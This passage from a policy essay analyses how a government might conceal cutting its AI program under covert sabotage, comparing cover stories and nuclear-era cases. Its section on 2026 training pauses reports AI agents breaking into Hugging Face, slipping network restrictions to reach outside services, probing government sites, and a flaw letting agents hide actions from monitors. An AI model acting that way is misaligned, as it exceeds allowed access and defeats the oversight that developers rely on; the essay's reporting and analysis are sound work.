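Some people guessed anyway, and by the 1970s academics had enough evidence to speculate seriously. Robert Kennedy's memoir, published in 1969 after his death, described the conversation with Dobrynin but denied that it had been a deal. Six of President Kennedy's former advisers acknowledged the private assurance in 1982, about twenty years after it was given and long after it could have hurt either brother in an election. In 1989 Theodore Sorensen, the president's former speechwriter, admitted that he had edited the memoir to make the trade look less explicit.

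The secrecy did hurt other people. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, had argued for a trade during the crisis, and Kennedy's inner circle vilified him for it afterwards. Khrushchev could not publicly claim the concession he had won, and when his colleagues removed him in 1964, Cuba was among their complaints. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later wrote that the secrecy had misled colleagues, successors and allies into believing that standing firm had been enough. One of those successors, Lyndon Johnson, had not been among the few who knew about the trade when he was vice president.

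A government that cut back an AI program would be in a harder position than Kennedy was. He gave up obsolete weapons whose replacement was almost ready, and he could show the public a Soviet withdrawal in return. The Target would be giving up something closer to its most advanced technology, and it might get only an end to the sabotage in return, which it could not mention. But it could choose its excuse as he did, by looking for a reason that would have justified the same decision without foreign pressure.

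### When a company stops training

In 2026 OpenAI stopped training its best model twice within three months. These were a company's decisions about its own models, and none of the accounts below attributes them to sabotage or to demands from a foreign government. The two pauses show how normal such a step can become, when for most of the history of AI it would have been big news.

In July, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately halted some uses of its strongest models in its research computing clusters. On August 7, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities. It slowed development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter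 security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

The second pause followed an incident on September 20. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper, describes how an agent working on a search task got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. An alarm went off within 15 minutes. OpenAI stopped training its newest models and said it would not restart the run in which this happened. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as expecting to have to "hit pause" again.

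Training resumed on October 1, eleven days after the incident. The public learned of this on October 23, as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) shows. For three weeks, anyone relying on OpenAI's announcements would have thought the models were still on hold. Nothing suggests that the company meant to deceive anyone, and it had never promised to keep training paused. But the case shows that a pause can end without outsiders noticing, even at a company under intense scrutiny.

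By November, stopping work had become routine. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards for each stage from research to public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now takes place offline, work stops automatically if monitors find that a model has reached the internet, and a central order can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If governments adopted that rule, every large run would stop for review at some point.

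Other companies have made the explanation even more familiar. According to the Beijing report, OpenAI's rival Anthropic paused non-essential training after its own incidents and moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work. The heads of both companies have called for a slowdown.

All this raises the share of pauses that have ordinary causes, which is why the estimate in the example fell from 86 to 60 percent. But people have also learned how long ordinary pauses last, so a government that wants to make a lasting cut will find it harder to pass off as one. In the second version of the example, 30 of the 50 pauses were made under pressure and 20 were ordinary safety pauses. If only one in twenty of the ordinary pauses lasts more than six months, but four in five of the pressured ones do, then one ordinary pause and 24 pressured ones would still be going after six months. A public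 that knew these rates would think it 96 percent likely that pressure was behind any pause that had lasted that long.

A safety review can be a very good explanation in the first weeks but a poor one by the following spring. The leader could then restart the program, which would confirm the excuse but end the concession. To keep the program stopped, he needs a second reason.

### Choosing an excuse

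Joseph and Malis expect a good cover story to be fairly cheap, less objectionable than the secret, and believable as a cause of what happened. Several explanations might meet that standard for an AI program, though they suit different kinds of cutback:

| Explanation | What it explains best | What outsiders could check | When it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety review | A paused run or a delayed release | Incident reports, findings of outside evaluators | When the developer has fixed the problem |
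| Power shortage | Delayed or canceled construction | Electricity data, building work | When new supply arrives |
| Chip shortage | Fewer or smaller training runs | Suppliers' sales, purchases by others | When deliveries catch up |
| Cost | A permanently smaller program | Published budgets | Possibly never |
| Reorganization | A closed line of research | Hiring and staff moves | When the new team starts work |

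One advantage of citing a safety review is that sabotage creates some of the evidence for it. In the opening hypothetical, the training run did fail four times, and a panel could honestly report that nobody understood why. Findings from outside experts can make the explanation more credible. Reuters reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. A government that published findings like these would have little need to explain why it had stopped. But it would also be inviting experts to look closely at failures that someone had caused deliberately.

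Safety measures can also explain why a program gets less done with the same equipment. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors, and says that stronger security brought "great cost and delays". A government could cite similar burdens for years. This would help the leader more than the Coercer, because the program would still have its chips.

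Claims of a shortage are easier to disprove. If a government blames a lack of power while its existing data centers run at full load and new lines go up outside, satellite images will show that the claim is false. The excuse is more convincing for a site the government has not built yet. Chips are harder to track, and chip shortages are common. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan in September because it was short of computing power. In the same month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about a possible industry-wide safety pause. An outsider who saw the company do less that autumn could reasonably have blamed either the shortage or the safety concerns.

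China could attribute a cutback to a chip shortage and blame US restrictions on its access to advanced chips. This would openly attribute the cutback to a foreign power, but it would portray the government as unable to continue rather than unwilling, which is probably less humiliating than surrender. The explanation would still be awkward for leaders who have promised technological self-reliance, and people would stop believing it as Chinese chip factories improved.

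Cost may be the best explanation for a lasting cut because it requires no incident, has no natural end date, and makes sense to anyone who hears that the largest training run in history was too expensive. It is much less convincing from a leader who has told the country that its survival depends on AI, particularly if the rival keeps spending. A reorganization can quietly end a particular line of research, such as fully automated AI research, but it does little to explain why a country needs fewer chips.

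Most governments would do best to combine two of these, as Kennedy's officials did when they cited both old missiles and new submarines. A safety review could explain the sudden stop, and a report on costs some months later could explain why the replacement was smaller. Both should contain as much truth as possible, since journalists and auditors will check them. Gradual change would help too. In another of Joseph and Malis's cases, Australian intelligence bugged the offices of East Timor's government during talks over oil revenue and learned the least that government would accept. Australia's negotiators spent weeks arguing towards that figure instead of demanding it on the first day, so that it looked like the result of hard bargaining.

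A safety review is a more believable explanation if the review panel was already meeting before the sabotage became public. A panel that has met every spring for five years attracts little notice, but one that first meets a week after newspapers report sabotage raises suspicion. Countries that already require safety reviews therefore have an advantage, although a government that set them up for honest reasons might be reluctant to compromise them by using them as an excuse.

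### An American president's audience

A president who slowed AI down in late 2026 would be doing what most Americans appear to want. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace about right, and 8 percent thought it too slow (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, adds that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half thought it extremely or very important for the government to compete with China.

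These figures make a safety explanation attractive as well as believable. But the poll asked about the speed of AI, not about giving in to a rival. Someone who wants slower development may be furious to learn that China brought it about by wrecking American computers. If a third of the 64 percent turned against a cutback for that reason, support would fall to about 43 percent. That fraction is a guess, and nobody seems to have measured it, but it shows how a popular policy could become unpopular once people knew what had caused it. Even a president with public opinion on his side would therefore have a reason to keep quiet about the sabotage.

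President Donald Trump has made it harder for himself to accept a slowdown. After OpenAI's September pause, he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that other people wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". If he then accepted a slowdown, he would lose some public support for reversing himself. The loss might be small, since 67 percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll already disapproved of how he was handling AI, and many of them would presumably welcome a change. Condon also reports that Trump had just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. A later cut could pass as part of that effort, although a suspicious public might then see China's influence in it.

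The United States has another possible cover because private companies do most of its AI work. A company can announce that it has stopped training without the White House saying anything. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that when OpenAI delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model on September 28, its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Industry leaders were due to meet Trump the following day. There is no reason to think the government ordered the delay, but if it had wanted one, OpenAI could have given the same explanation. OpenAI also advocates international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop, so a president could say he was following the industry's advice.

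The weakness of this arrangement is the number of people who would know. A company would have to deceive its engineers or ask them to lie, and congressional committees and reporters could call plenty of former employees. In Joseph and Malis's terms, the United States is fairly transparent. That makes exposure more likely, but it also makes the official explanation more believable if months pass without a leak.

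### A Chinese leader's audience

China's government can keep suspected sabotage out of the news, but Chinese citizens know this, so they can infer very little from the absence of reports. If a famous national project shrank without explanation, they would have good reason to wonder whether foreigners had sabotaged it. A Chinese leader may therefore need a cover story more than an American leader does, even if fewer people could punish him for a bad one.

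The people who could punish a leader for scaling back the program are senior officials, who seem to be more hawkish than the public and may know about the sabotage. A cover story would not fool them, but it might give them something to tell their subordinates, and it would let the leadership avoid a formal discussion of whether it had yielded.

National targets would make a retreat easier to notice. In 2017 China's State Council set a goal of making the country the world's leading center of AI innovation by 2030. A leader who cut the program a few years before that date would appear to be abandoning a plan he had approved.

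The government's 2025 "AI Plus" policy offers a way round this, because it aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services. A leader could close a giant training project, move its chips and engineers into factories and hospitals, and call this the next stage of the national plan. The move would look sensible to many economists, but the Coercer would be less satisfied because the chips could be moved back to training.

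Safety would also be a plausible reason in China. The Beijing newspaper report on OpenAI's pause drew on the state broadcaster and described the incidents in detail, so Chinese readers have already heard that leading American companies lost control of their agents and stopped training. A Chinese official could present a pause as a refusal to repeat the Americans' mistakes. The country would then look more responsible than its rival, and the pause would not look like surrender.

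### Whether anyone would mind

Yielding on AI may be less unpopular than much of the argument for deniability assumes. Few people are as attached to a training run as they are to national territory, and most would lose nothing they use. OpenAI's September pause left ChatGPT and its paid services running as usual, and a cut to a government project could also leave such services running.

The yielding condition shows roughly how much the popularity of a cut matters. The leader in that example valued the program at 40 and lost 30 if the public blamed foreign pressure. Suppose slowing AI is popular, so the cut itself gains him some support. If that support is worth more than 20 to him, he yields even when everyone knows about the pressure, and he doesn't need secrecy at home. If the public thinks pressure is 60 percent likely, as in the example with common pauses, a gain of just over 8 is enough.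 A mediocre excuse may therefore be enough for a popular cut, while an unpopular one would need a very good excuse.

Yielding would probably hurt a leader most politically if he had made AI a matter of national prestige and the rival kept building while his own program shrank. People might also turn against a cut that took away jobs or services they depended on. In the United States, many voters are worried about losing work to AI, so they might even see a smaller program as protection. A Chinese leader with a published goal for 2030 has more prestige at stake, and has to persuade a small group of officials who may not care about polls.

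## Weapons programs under pressure and what lasted

No government has admitted to cutting an AI program because a rival sabotaged it. The closest evidence comes from states pressured over nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and five of those cases are documented well enough to compare. Each government still had something it could choose to keep, unlike Syria in 2007, whose reactor had already been destroyed when its leaders had to respond.

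| Case | Pressure | Who admitted the pressure | How the Target explained its response | Who checked | Did the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran after Stuxnet, 2010 | Computer sabotage, alongside open UN sanctions | Nobody admitted the sabotage | Minor damage, already repaired | IAEA inspectors | No cutback followed |
| Taiwan, 1976–1988 | Private American threats to end nuclear exports | Both governments, mostly in private | Peaceful intentions in public, "routine maintenance" to reactor staff | American teams and the IAEA | Not until 1988 |
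| Iraq, 1991 | UN demands and sanctions after a lost war | The Security Council, openly | No explanation until March 1992 | Nobody watched the destruction | Yes, but inspectors could not confirm it |
| Iran, 2003–2005 | Exposure of secret sites, threat of referral to the Security Council | The governments involved, openly | A voluntary step | The IAEA, for enrichment only | Under two years for enrichment, longer for weapons work |
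| Libya, 2003 | Sanctions, secret talks, possibly fear of invasion | The United States, which claimed credit | A free choice | The IAEA and other inspectors | Yes, for the nuclear program |

### Iran after Stuxnet

Thousands of centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, spin uranium gas to concentrate the form of uranium that reactors and bombs use. Stuxnet, the worm that Abecassis cited as a disappointing example of sabotage, damaged some of these machines around the end of 2009. Most outside experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially admitted a role.

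Iran first denied that the Stuxnet worm had done any damage, according to CBS News' *Iran Confirms Stuxnet Worm Halted Centrifuges*. On November 29, 2010, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad told reporters that Iran's enemies had used software to cause problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges." The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran says nuclear sites affected by Stuxnet virus* calls this Iran's first admission that a computer attack had affected the machines. He added that Iranian experts had found the cause and that the attackers could not do it again. He would not say whether Stuxnet was responsible, according to *Ahmadinejad* (2010), a news report from Tehran.

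He could not easily deny everything, because IAEA inspectors had access to the plant. A few days earlier the agency had reported that Iran had temporarily halted most of its enrichment work that month, though inspectors did not know why. Iran had also removed about 1,000 centrifuges from Natanz, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*. The institute thought the saboteurs might have succeeded for a while if they had wanted only a limited setback that was hard to detect.

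Centrifuges are delicate, so Ahmadinejad could have backed down quietly by announcing a slower program on technical grounds. Instead, he told the country that the trouble with the centrifuges was over, and Iran went on enriching uranium. Iran did not comply with most of what the Security Council's resolutions required, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2021).

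Those resolutions may explain why deniability had so little effect. The Council had been publicly ordering Iran to stop enrichment since 2006, so Iranians would have read a cutback as surrender to it, whatever they believed about the Stuxnet worm. In the yielding condition, silence about Stuxnet could barely have lowered q, the chance that people at home blame foreign pressure. A Coercer that openly campaigned for limits on a rival's AI program while secretly sabotaging it would have the same problem.

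It is also unclear whether anyone privately told Iran's leaders what would make the attacks stop. If nobody did, the leaders had no demand to comply with, and Stuxnet is better evidence about whether sabotage can delay a program than about whether it can coerce a government.

Five years later, in July 2015, Iran did openly accept limits in a nuclear deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Council's earlier demands lapsed when the deal took effect on January 16, 2016. The United States withdrew in 2018. In September 2025 the three European countries cited Iranian violations and used a special clause to restore the old resolutions, including the ban on enrichment. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, no other country could block the move. The deal had failed by then, but it still gave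 Iran's critics terms to cite and a penalty to impose, neither of which was available to whoever released Stuxnet.

### Taiwan's private promises

Taiwan came closer to double silence, although the pressure came from its protector and involved no sabotage. According to The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019), Taiwan wanted the materials, facilities and knowledge to build a nuclear bomb within a few months, without necessarily deciding to build one. Its Canadian research reactor was the same model that had produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test, but Taiwan still needed a way to reprocess the used fuel to separate out the plutonium.

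*U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) collects the declassified American record. In September 1976 Ambassador Leonard Unger privately told Taiwan's government that it must not reprocess fuel on the island. The government replied in writing that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". Premier Chiang Ching-kuo gave Unger the same assurance in person, and a few days later his cabinet publicly said it had no intention of developing nuclear weapons.

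By January American officials had learned that Taiwan's Institute for Nuclear Energy Research was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing technology. Soon after, someone, most likely an IAEA inspector, told them about an opening in the reactor's fuel pond that no safeguards covered. In March 1977 the new Carter administration therefore demanded much more. Taiwan was to end all work leading to weapons-usable material, send its plutonium to the United States, and stop the reactor. Chiang gave way in April.

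Only a few people at the institute knew why the reactor had stopped. The rest thought it was down for routine maintenance. By May, Victor Cheng, the secretary-general of Taiwan's atomic energy council, wanted to plan for a restart. The Americans knew that the staff would become suspicious if the maintenance went on too long, but they asked him to be patient. The reactor stayed off for the rest of the year, even as the maintenance explanation became less believable.

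*The Taiwan Research Reactor* (1977), a secret State Department cable from that December, lists the terms for restarting the reactor. Taiwan would ship its used fuel to a site the United States chose. Until then, IAEA inspectors would measure the fuel in the cooling pond, watch workers move it to dry storage, and seal each storage location. They would do this often enough that the pond never held more than a quarter of a reactor core, or about 50 fuel elements. The United States would also keep "unlimited access" to all of Taiwan's nuclear facilities, and the arrangement could work without the Taiwanese public knowing about it.

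The written terms proved useful in 1978, when a visiting American team found laser research that might lead to uranium enrichment. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance accepted that Taiwan had not been trying to evade the agreement, since nobody had made clear whether it covered such work. But in the State Department's *Follow-up to Nuclear Team Visit* (1978), he instructed the ambassador to quote the third point of the "secret agreement", ask for an end to all laser enrichment research, and warn that another such case could end nuclear exports to Taiwan. He also told the ambassador to complain that after 15 months Taiwan had still not converted a laboratory designed to produce plutonium metal.

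Chiang was angrier than Unger had ever seen him. He said the United States treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", but within a week he promised that his government was doing no enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water work. This weakens one objection to quiet concessions, because a Coercer that cannot accuse the Target in public can still do so in private, provided the Target has privately agreed to something specific. The government in the opening hypothetical had made no such agreement.

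Taiwan still broke its promises. An American team found nothing suspicious in May 1979, but some Taiwanese officials resented the limits, and one had told a defense symposium that "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer". In the 1980s the institute secretly began work on a hot cell, a shielded space for handling highly radioactive material, where it could have separated plutonium. The CIA had recruited the institute's deputy director, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, and brought him out of Taiwan in January 1988. American officials then visited the institute and found the hot cell before Taiwan had separated any plutonium.

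They insisted that Taiwan dismantle it and close the reactor, and the Reagan administration had President Lee Teng-hui sign another renunciation of weapons research. Taiwan also gave up its heavy water, which that type of reactor needs to run. The National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* (2014) lists several files on its transfer to the United States in May and June 1988. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan’s Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (1997) described strong American and IAEA constraints on the program, and no public evidence suggests that Taiwan has resumed it since.

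The reversal suggests that inspections may not be enough, because American officials had been entitled to go anywhere and still needed a spy. Taiwan's cover stories added to the difficulty. David Albright, who wrote a book on the program, told CNN in a report carried by ABC 17 News that they were "unbelievably good" because Taiwan always presented the research as civilian. Forbidden AI research would be at least as easy to disguise.

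The American position was also unusually strong. Taiwan relied on the United States for its defense and its nuclear power industry, and Burr points out that its authoritarian leaders could make nuclear decisions without considering public opinion. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2007) presented Taiwan as an example of a successful and mostly secret campaign, but gave little reason for optimism that it could be repeated with Iran. A rival power would be even less likely to give American inspectors free access to its AI laboratories.

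### Iraq's secret disarmament

After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 required it to declare its chemical, biological and long-range missile programs and let UNSCOM, the UN inspection commission, supervise their destruction. Iraq declared some weapons and hid others. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden, and in March 1992 it told UNSCOM about the destruction.

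Iraq had hidden two-thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons, according to a chart by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Destroying them without inspectors broke the same resolution that required Iraq to disarm. It also meant that UNSCOM had to check Iraq's claim about weapons that no longer existed. Five years after the destruction, the inspectors still could not account for all of Iraq's prohibited weapons.

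Iraq had disarmed. Kerr's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* reports that Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for weapons after the 2003 invasion, told the Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear program after the 1991 war. Duelfer's Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had kept the knowledge to make chemical weapons again, and that its intelligence service had run secret laboratories, mainly for its own operations. The Independent quotes the group's finding of "no evidence" that scientists were producing chemical or biological weapons agents in them.

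A truthful government can struggle to prove that it has no weapons left if inspectors believe it could hide them well. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a country still has hidden weapons. If such a country could hide them successfully 80 percent of the time, a search that finds nothing lowers the inspector's estimate only to 44 percent. If it could hide them only 20 percent of the time, the same search lowers the estimate to 17 percent. These figures are invented, but Iraq was much closer to the first case because it had already shown that it could keep most of an arsenal from inspectors. If inspectors had watched the destruction in 1991, they would have had far less to search for.

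Saddam Hussein may have had reasons to leave doubt about whether he still had weapons of mass destruction. According to the Iraq Survey Group, senior Iraqi officials regarded Iran as their main regional enemy, and Saddam believed that such weapons had saved his government several times, including in the war with Iran. Announcing that he had none left might have satisfied the Americans but would have shown Iran that he was weaker. A country that secretly scaled back its AI program could face a similar choice if it had more than one rival.

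American analysts, meanwhile, had little else to go on. Duelfer said they lacked "ground truth" because the United States had very little contact with Iraq and few sources there, according to PBS NewsHour's *Iraq Report Shows Saddam Had No WMD* (2004). So although the concession lasted twelve years, it did nothing to prevent an invasion that the Bush administration justified largely by the weapons Iraq no longer had. The administration might have invaded anyway, but Iraq's secrecy removed the best evidence against the official case for war.

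The closest AI equivalent would be a government secretly deleting a dangerous model's weights, then having to convince a rival that it had kept no copy.

### Iran's two halts

In 2002 and 2003 the world learned that Iran had been building nuclear facilities it had not declared. Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment in October 2003, but the parties soon disagreed about what the suspension covered. They made a second agreement in Paris in November 2004. The text circulated by the IAEA (2004) described the suspension as "a voluntary confidence building measure and not a legal obligation". It also included an invitation for the IAEA to verify and monitor the suspension.

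The Europeans accepted this wording knowing that Iran was under pressure. Iran wanted to avoid referral to the Security Council, and NTI, an American nonprofit concerned with nuclear weapons, observed that it had "once again" conceded just enough to do so. The wording let Iranian leaders say that they had not given up what they considered their right to enrich uranium. The Europeans gave up little at first by accepting it, since inspectors could see that the machines were idle whatever anyone called the agreement.

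The voluntary suspension was harder to enforce. When Iran resumed uranium conversion, the step before enrichment, in August 2005, it could say that it was breaking no law. Other governments still noticed at once and responded. On February 4, 2006, the IAEA's board called on Iran to "re-establish full and sustained suspension", according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, and later that year the Security Council made the request legally binding. In the resuming condition, b, the penalty for breaking a public promise, was probably small but not zero. The inspectors also brought d, the chance of detection, close to 1. Iran resumed anyway, which suggests that it valued enrichment more than it feared the sanctions that followed.

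Iran had meanwhile made a separate concession without announcing it. In November 2007 the US intelligence agencies judged "with high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003. They used "program" to mean weapons design and secret work to produce uranium for weapons, not the enrichment plants that Iran had declared. The agencies thought Iran had acted mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure after the exposure of its undeclared work, according to the text in World Politics Review's *NIE on Iran’s Nuclear Weapons*. Iran could hardly take credit for the halt because it had always denied having a weapons program.

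Iran's halt to its weapons work is the best example of a quiet concession in the five cases, and it lasted longer than the public one. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran’s nuclear ambitions on hold, U.S. agencies conclude* reported that the agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted the work by mid-2007. In 2015 the IAEA found that Iran's coordinated effort had ended in 2003, although some relevant activities had continued until 2009.

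Halting enrichment was more valuable than halting weapons design, though. Designing a weapon takes mainly scientists, computers and some testing equipment, and a government can restart that work fairly quickly. Producing enough enriched uranium takes years, and Iran was installing centrifuges at Natanz again in 2006. It may have stopped the weapons work because it could wait. The American agencies judged that Iran was at least keeping open the option of building a weapon. A government could similarly end a notorious AI research project while still building the data centers that would let it catch up later.

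The discovery also embarrassed the United States, which had made it. The Bush administration was trying to organize sanctions against Iran when it published the judgment in December 2007, and the opening sentence seemed to undercut both that campaign and any case for military action. President Bush called the wording "eye-popping", according to the CIA's *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran’s Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*. A Coercer that finds evidence of a quiet concession may therefore hesitate to publicize it, since its allies might conclude that they can stop applying pressure.

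### Libya's free choice

Libya approached Britain in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq, and spent nine months in secret talks with British and American officials. On December 19 it announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and limit the range of its missiles.

Treky (2003), in *Letter dated 19 December 2003 from the Permanent Representative*, gave the United Nations Libya's official explanation. According to the letter, Libya had called for the Middle East and Africa to be free of weapons of mass destruction, had received no serious response, and had then tried to develop its own defenses. After talks with American and British experts, it had decided "of its own free will" to eliminate its weapons programs, and it hoped other countries would follow its example. Libya also promised "immediate international monitoring" and accepted the Additional Protocol,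 which lets the IAEA inspect more places at short notice.

President Bush said the Iraq war and the effort to stop North Korea's program had sent a clear message to countries such as Libya, PBS NewsHour (2003) reported. This was contradicted cover, in which the Target calls the change its own idea while the Coercer claims credit. Libya's concession survived the contradiction. The Security Council's president, Stefan Tafrov of Bulgaria, was more tactful and said that Libya would abandon its programs "voluntarily", according to the United Nations' *Press Statement on Libya by Security Council President* (2003).

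The IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, was in Tripoli with inspectors within ten days. The Daily Star (2003) reported that they saw equipment that could enrich uranium but was not running. Washington refused to ease its pressure that week, so Libya had to let the inspectors in before it got any reward. In early 2004 Libya shipped much of its nuclear equipment to the United States, and the program never resumed. But Muammar Gaddafi had concealed some chemical weapons, which the new government declared after rebels overthrew him in 2011.

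The motive remains in dispute. Bush said Gaddafi feared invasion, but Libya also wanted an end to sanctions. It had already agreed to pay $2.7 billion to the families of the 270 people killed in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and the United States had kept its own embargo, partly because of Libya's weapons programs. The nuclear program was also far from producing a bomb. In terms of the yielding condition, Gaddafi gave up a small V for a large gain, and might have done so regardless of what US officials said.

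He also had little to fear from voters, though he risked looking weak to his officials and to other Arab governments. An elected leader whose rival boasted about forcing him to stop a popular AI project might find the phrase "free will" much less useful. But Libya at least shows that a government can keep its promises even after the other side contradicts its face-saving words.

### Lasting and being believed

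Some governments saved face and still accepted monitoring. Libya and Iran each called their concessions voluntary in the same document that provided for monitoring, and Taiwan accepted inspectors while telling its reactor staff a story about maintenance. The Target could in principle accept monitoring of its AI program and call it a "technical review", but it would have to tell someone outside its government what it had agreed to limit.

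The effect of secrecy also depends on the audience. Taiwan hid its concession from most of its own people but showed it to the Americans. Iraq hid the destruction from the inspectors it needed to convince, and then had only its own account to offer them. A leader can lower the capitulation cost by hiding the pressure from the public. But hiding the concession from the Coercer helps the leader at home no more than disclosing it privately would, and may prolong the pressure.

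Verification did less to make concessions last than to make them believable. The Target's remaining equipment gives a better idea of which ones endured:

| Concession | Did outsiders monitor it? | What the Target kept | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's promises, 1976–1978 | Yes | The reactor and its experts | No |
| Taiwan's shutdown, 1988 | Yes | Its experts | Yes |
| Iraq's destruction, 1991 | No | Its experts | Yes, until the 2003 invasion |
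| Iran's enrichment suspension | Yes | Centrifuges and experts | No |
| Iran's weapons halt, 2003 | No | Experts and declared enrichment plants | Largely, at least until 2007 |
| Libya's nuclear program, 2003 | Yes | Little of value | Yes |

Taiwan and Iran broke monitored promises while they still had the equipment, but Taiwan, Iraq and Libya did not restart their programs after losing it. Iran's halt to weapons work is the exception, because Iran mostly left that work alone for years even though it needed little equipment.

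Six concessions by four governments are too few to establish a rule. A government that hands over its equipment may already have decided to stop for good, in which case the handover would be more a result of that decision than a cause of it. Taiwan gave up the reactor only after the Americans had caught it cheating, so fear of discovery may have restrained it as much as the lack of a reactor did. Sanctions and, for some years, inspectors would have made it hard for Iraq to rebuild. Still, the pattern fits the earlier comparison of how quickly a government could reverse different AI cutbacks.

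Whether others believed the Target had cut back mattered separately, because it determined what the Target received in return. Inspections helped Libya get sanctions relief. Iran got no relief for its halt while the halt was secret, and Iraq was invaded even though it had disarmed. A Target that wanted the sabotage to stop would therefore need the Coercer to believe it had cut back, even if nobody else knew.

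### What the record leaves out

Stuxnet is the only one of these cases that involved covert, unacknowledged sabotage, and it produced no visible concession. The others involved private threats to cut off trade, Security Council demands, exposure, or fear of invasion. In those cases the government knew who was making the demand and roughly what would satisfy it. The hypothetical government with four failed training runs might not know either of these things.

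All four governments were also weaker than the states pressing them, and none depended on winning a competitive national election against an opposition free to call the leader a coward. Iran came closest, with contested presidential elections, but its supreme leader controlled nuclear policy. The cases therefore provide little evidence about how an American president would respond to Chinese sabotage, or whether China's leaders would respond to American pressure as Taiwan did. The inspectors also had easier objects to count than AI inspectors would, because a reactor's fuel elements are few, heavy and radioactive, while someone can copy a trained model onto a portable drive.

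The most successful quiet concessions may be missing from the historical record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments made 20 such concessions, kept ten and quietly reversed ten. If eight of the reversals came to light, through spies or satellites, but only one of the lasting concessions did, historians would know of nine cases and find that 89 percent had failed, although the true failure rate was 50 percent.

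The bias could also run the other way and make sabotage look more effective than it is. A reversal that nobody detected would be missing from the record. If a Coercer tried sabotage and the Target repaired the damage, neither side might have a reason to mention it.

Taiwan shows how much depends on exposure. Its case became news in March 1988, when the New York Times reported that Taiwan had stopped building a secret plant that could have produced plutonium, according to a summary in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). If Taiwan had kept its 1976 promise, there would have been no hot cell and no story, and few people would have looked for the files. Taiwan's former military chief, Hau Pei-tsun, did not say until 2000 that researchers had simulated nuclear tests on a computer, as the Taipei Times (2000) reported.

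Official secrecy slows the correction of these errors, as it did with the missiles in Turkey. The US government released the 1977 cable on Taiwan's reactor in December 2015, after 38 years, with passages still missing. At that pace, if an AI program were halted in 2026, historians would first read a similar cable about it in 2064.

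## How a quiet concession could be checked and made to last

A Coercer that denies any sabotage has no obvious grounds for inspecting the results. If it asks to see how small the Target's AI program has become, the Target can reply that a country that did nothing has no right to check. Inspections would also embarrass the Target, which would struggle to explain why foreigners were counting its chips if it had just called its cutback a "technical review". Libya and Taiwan let inspectors in and still kept a face-saving story, but both knew who was making the demands and what would meet those demands.

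The Coercer can avoid part of the difficulty by keeping its demand separate from its sabotage. Governments often complain about rivals' weapons without having attacked them. An envoy can say that his government would feel safer if a certain site stayed below a certain size, without mentioning the failed training runs. The Target's leaders will infer the connection. The Coercer then has to find out whether the site stays small, and the Target needs a reason to keep it small.

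| Method | What the Coercer learns | What the Target's public learns | Effect on a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching from outside | Roughly how busy the known large sites are | Nothing | Some risk of detection |
| Confidential disclosure | Whatever the Target reports | Nothing, unless someone leaks it | Higher risk of detection, and terms to cite in private |
| Technical checks on chips | Whether declared chips did forbidden work | Perhaps that new equipment has arrived | High risk of detection, but only at declared sites |
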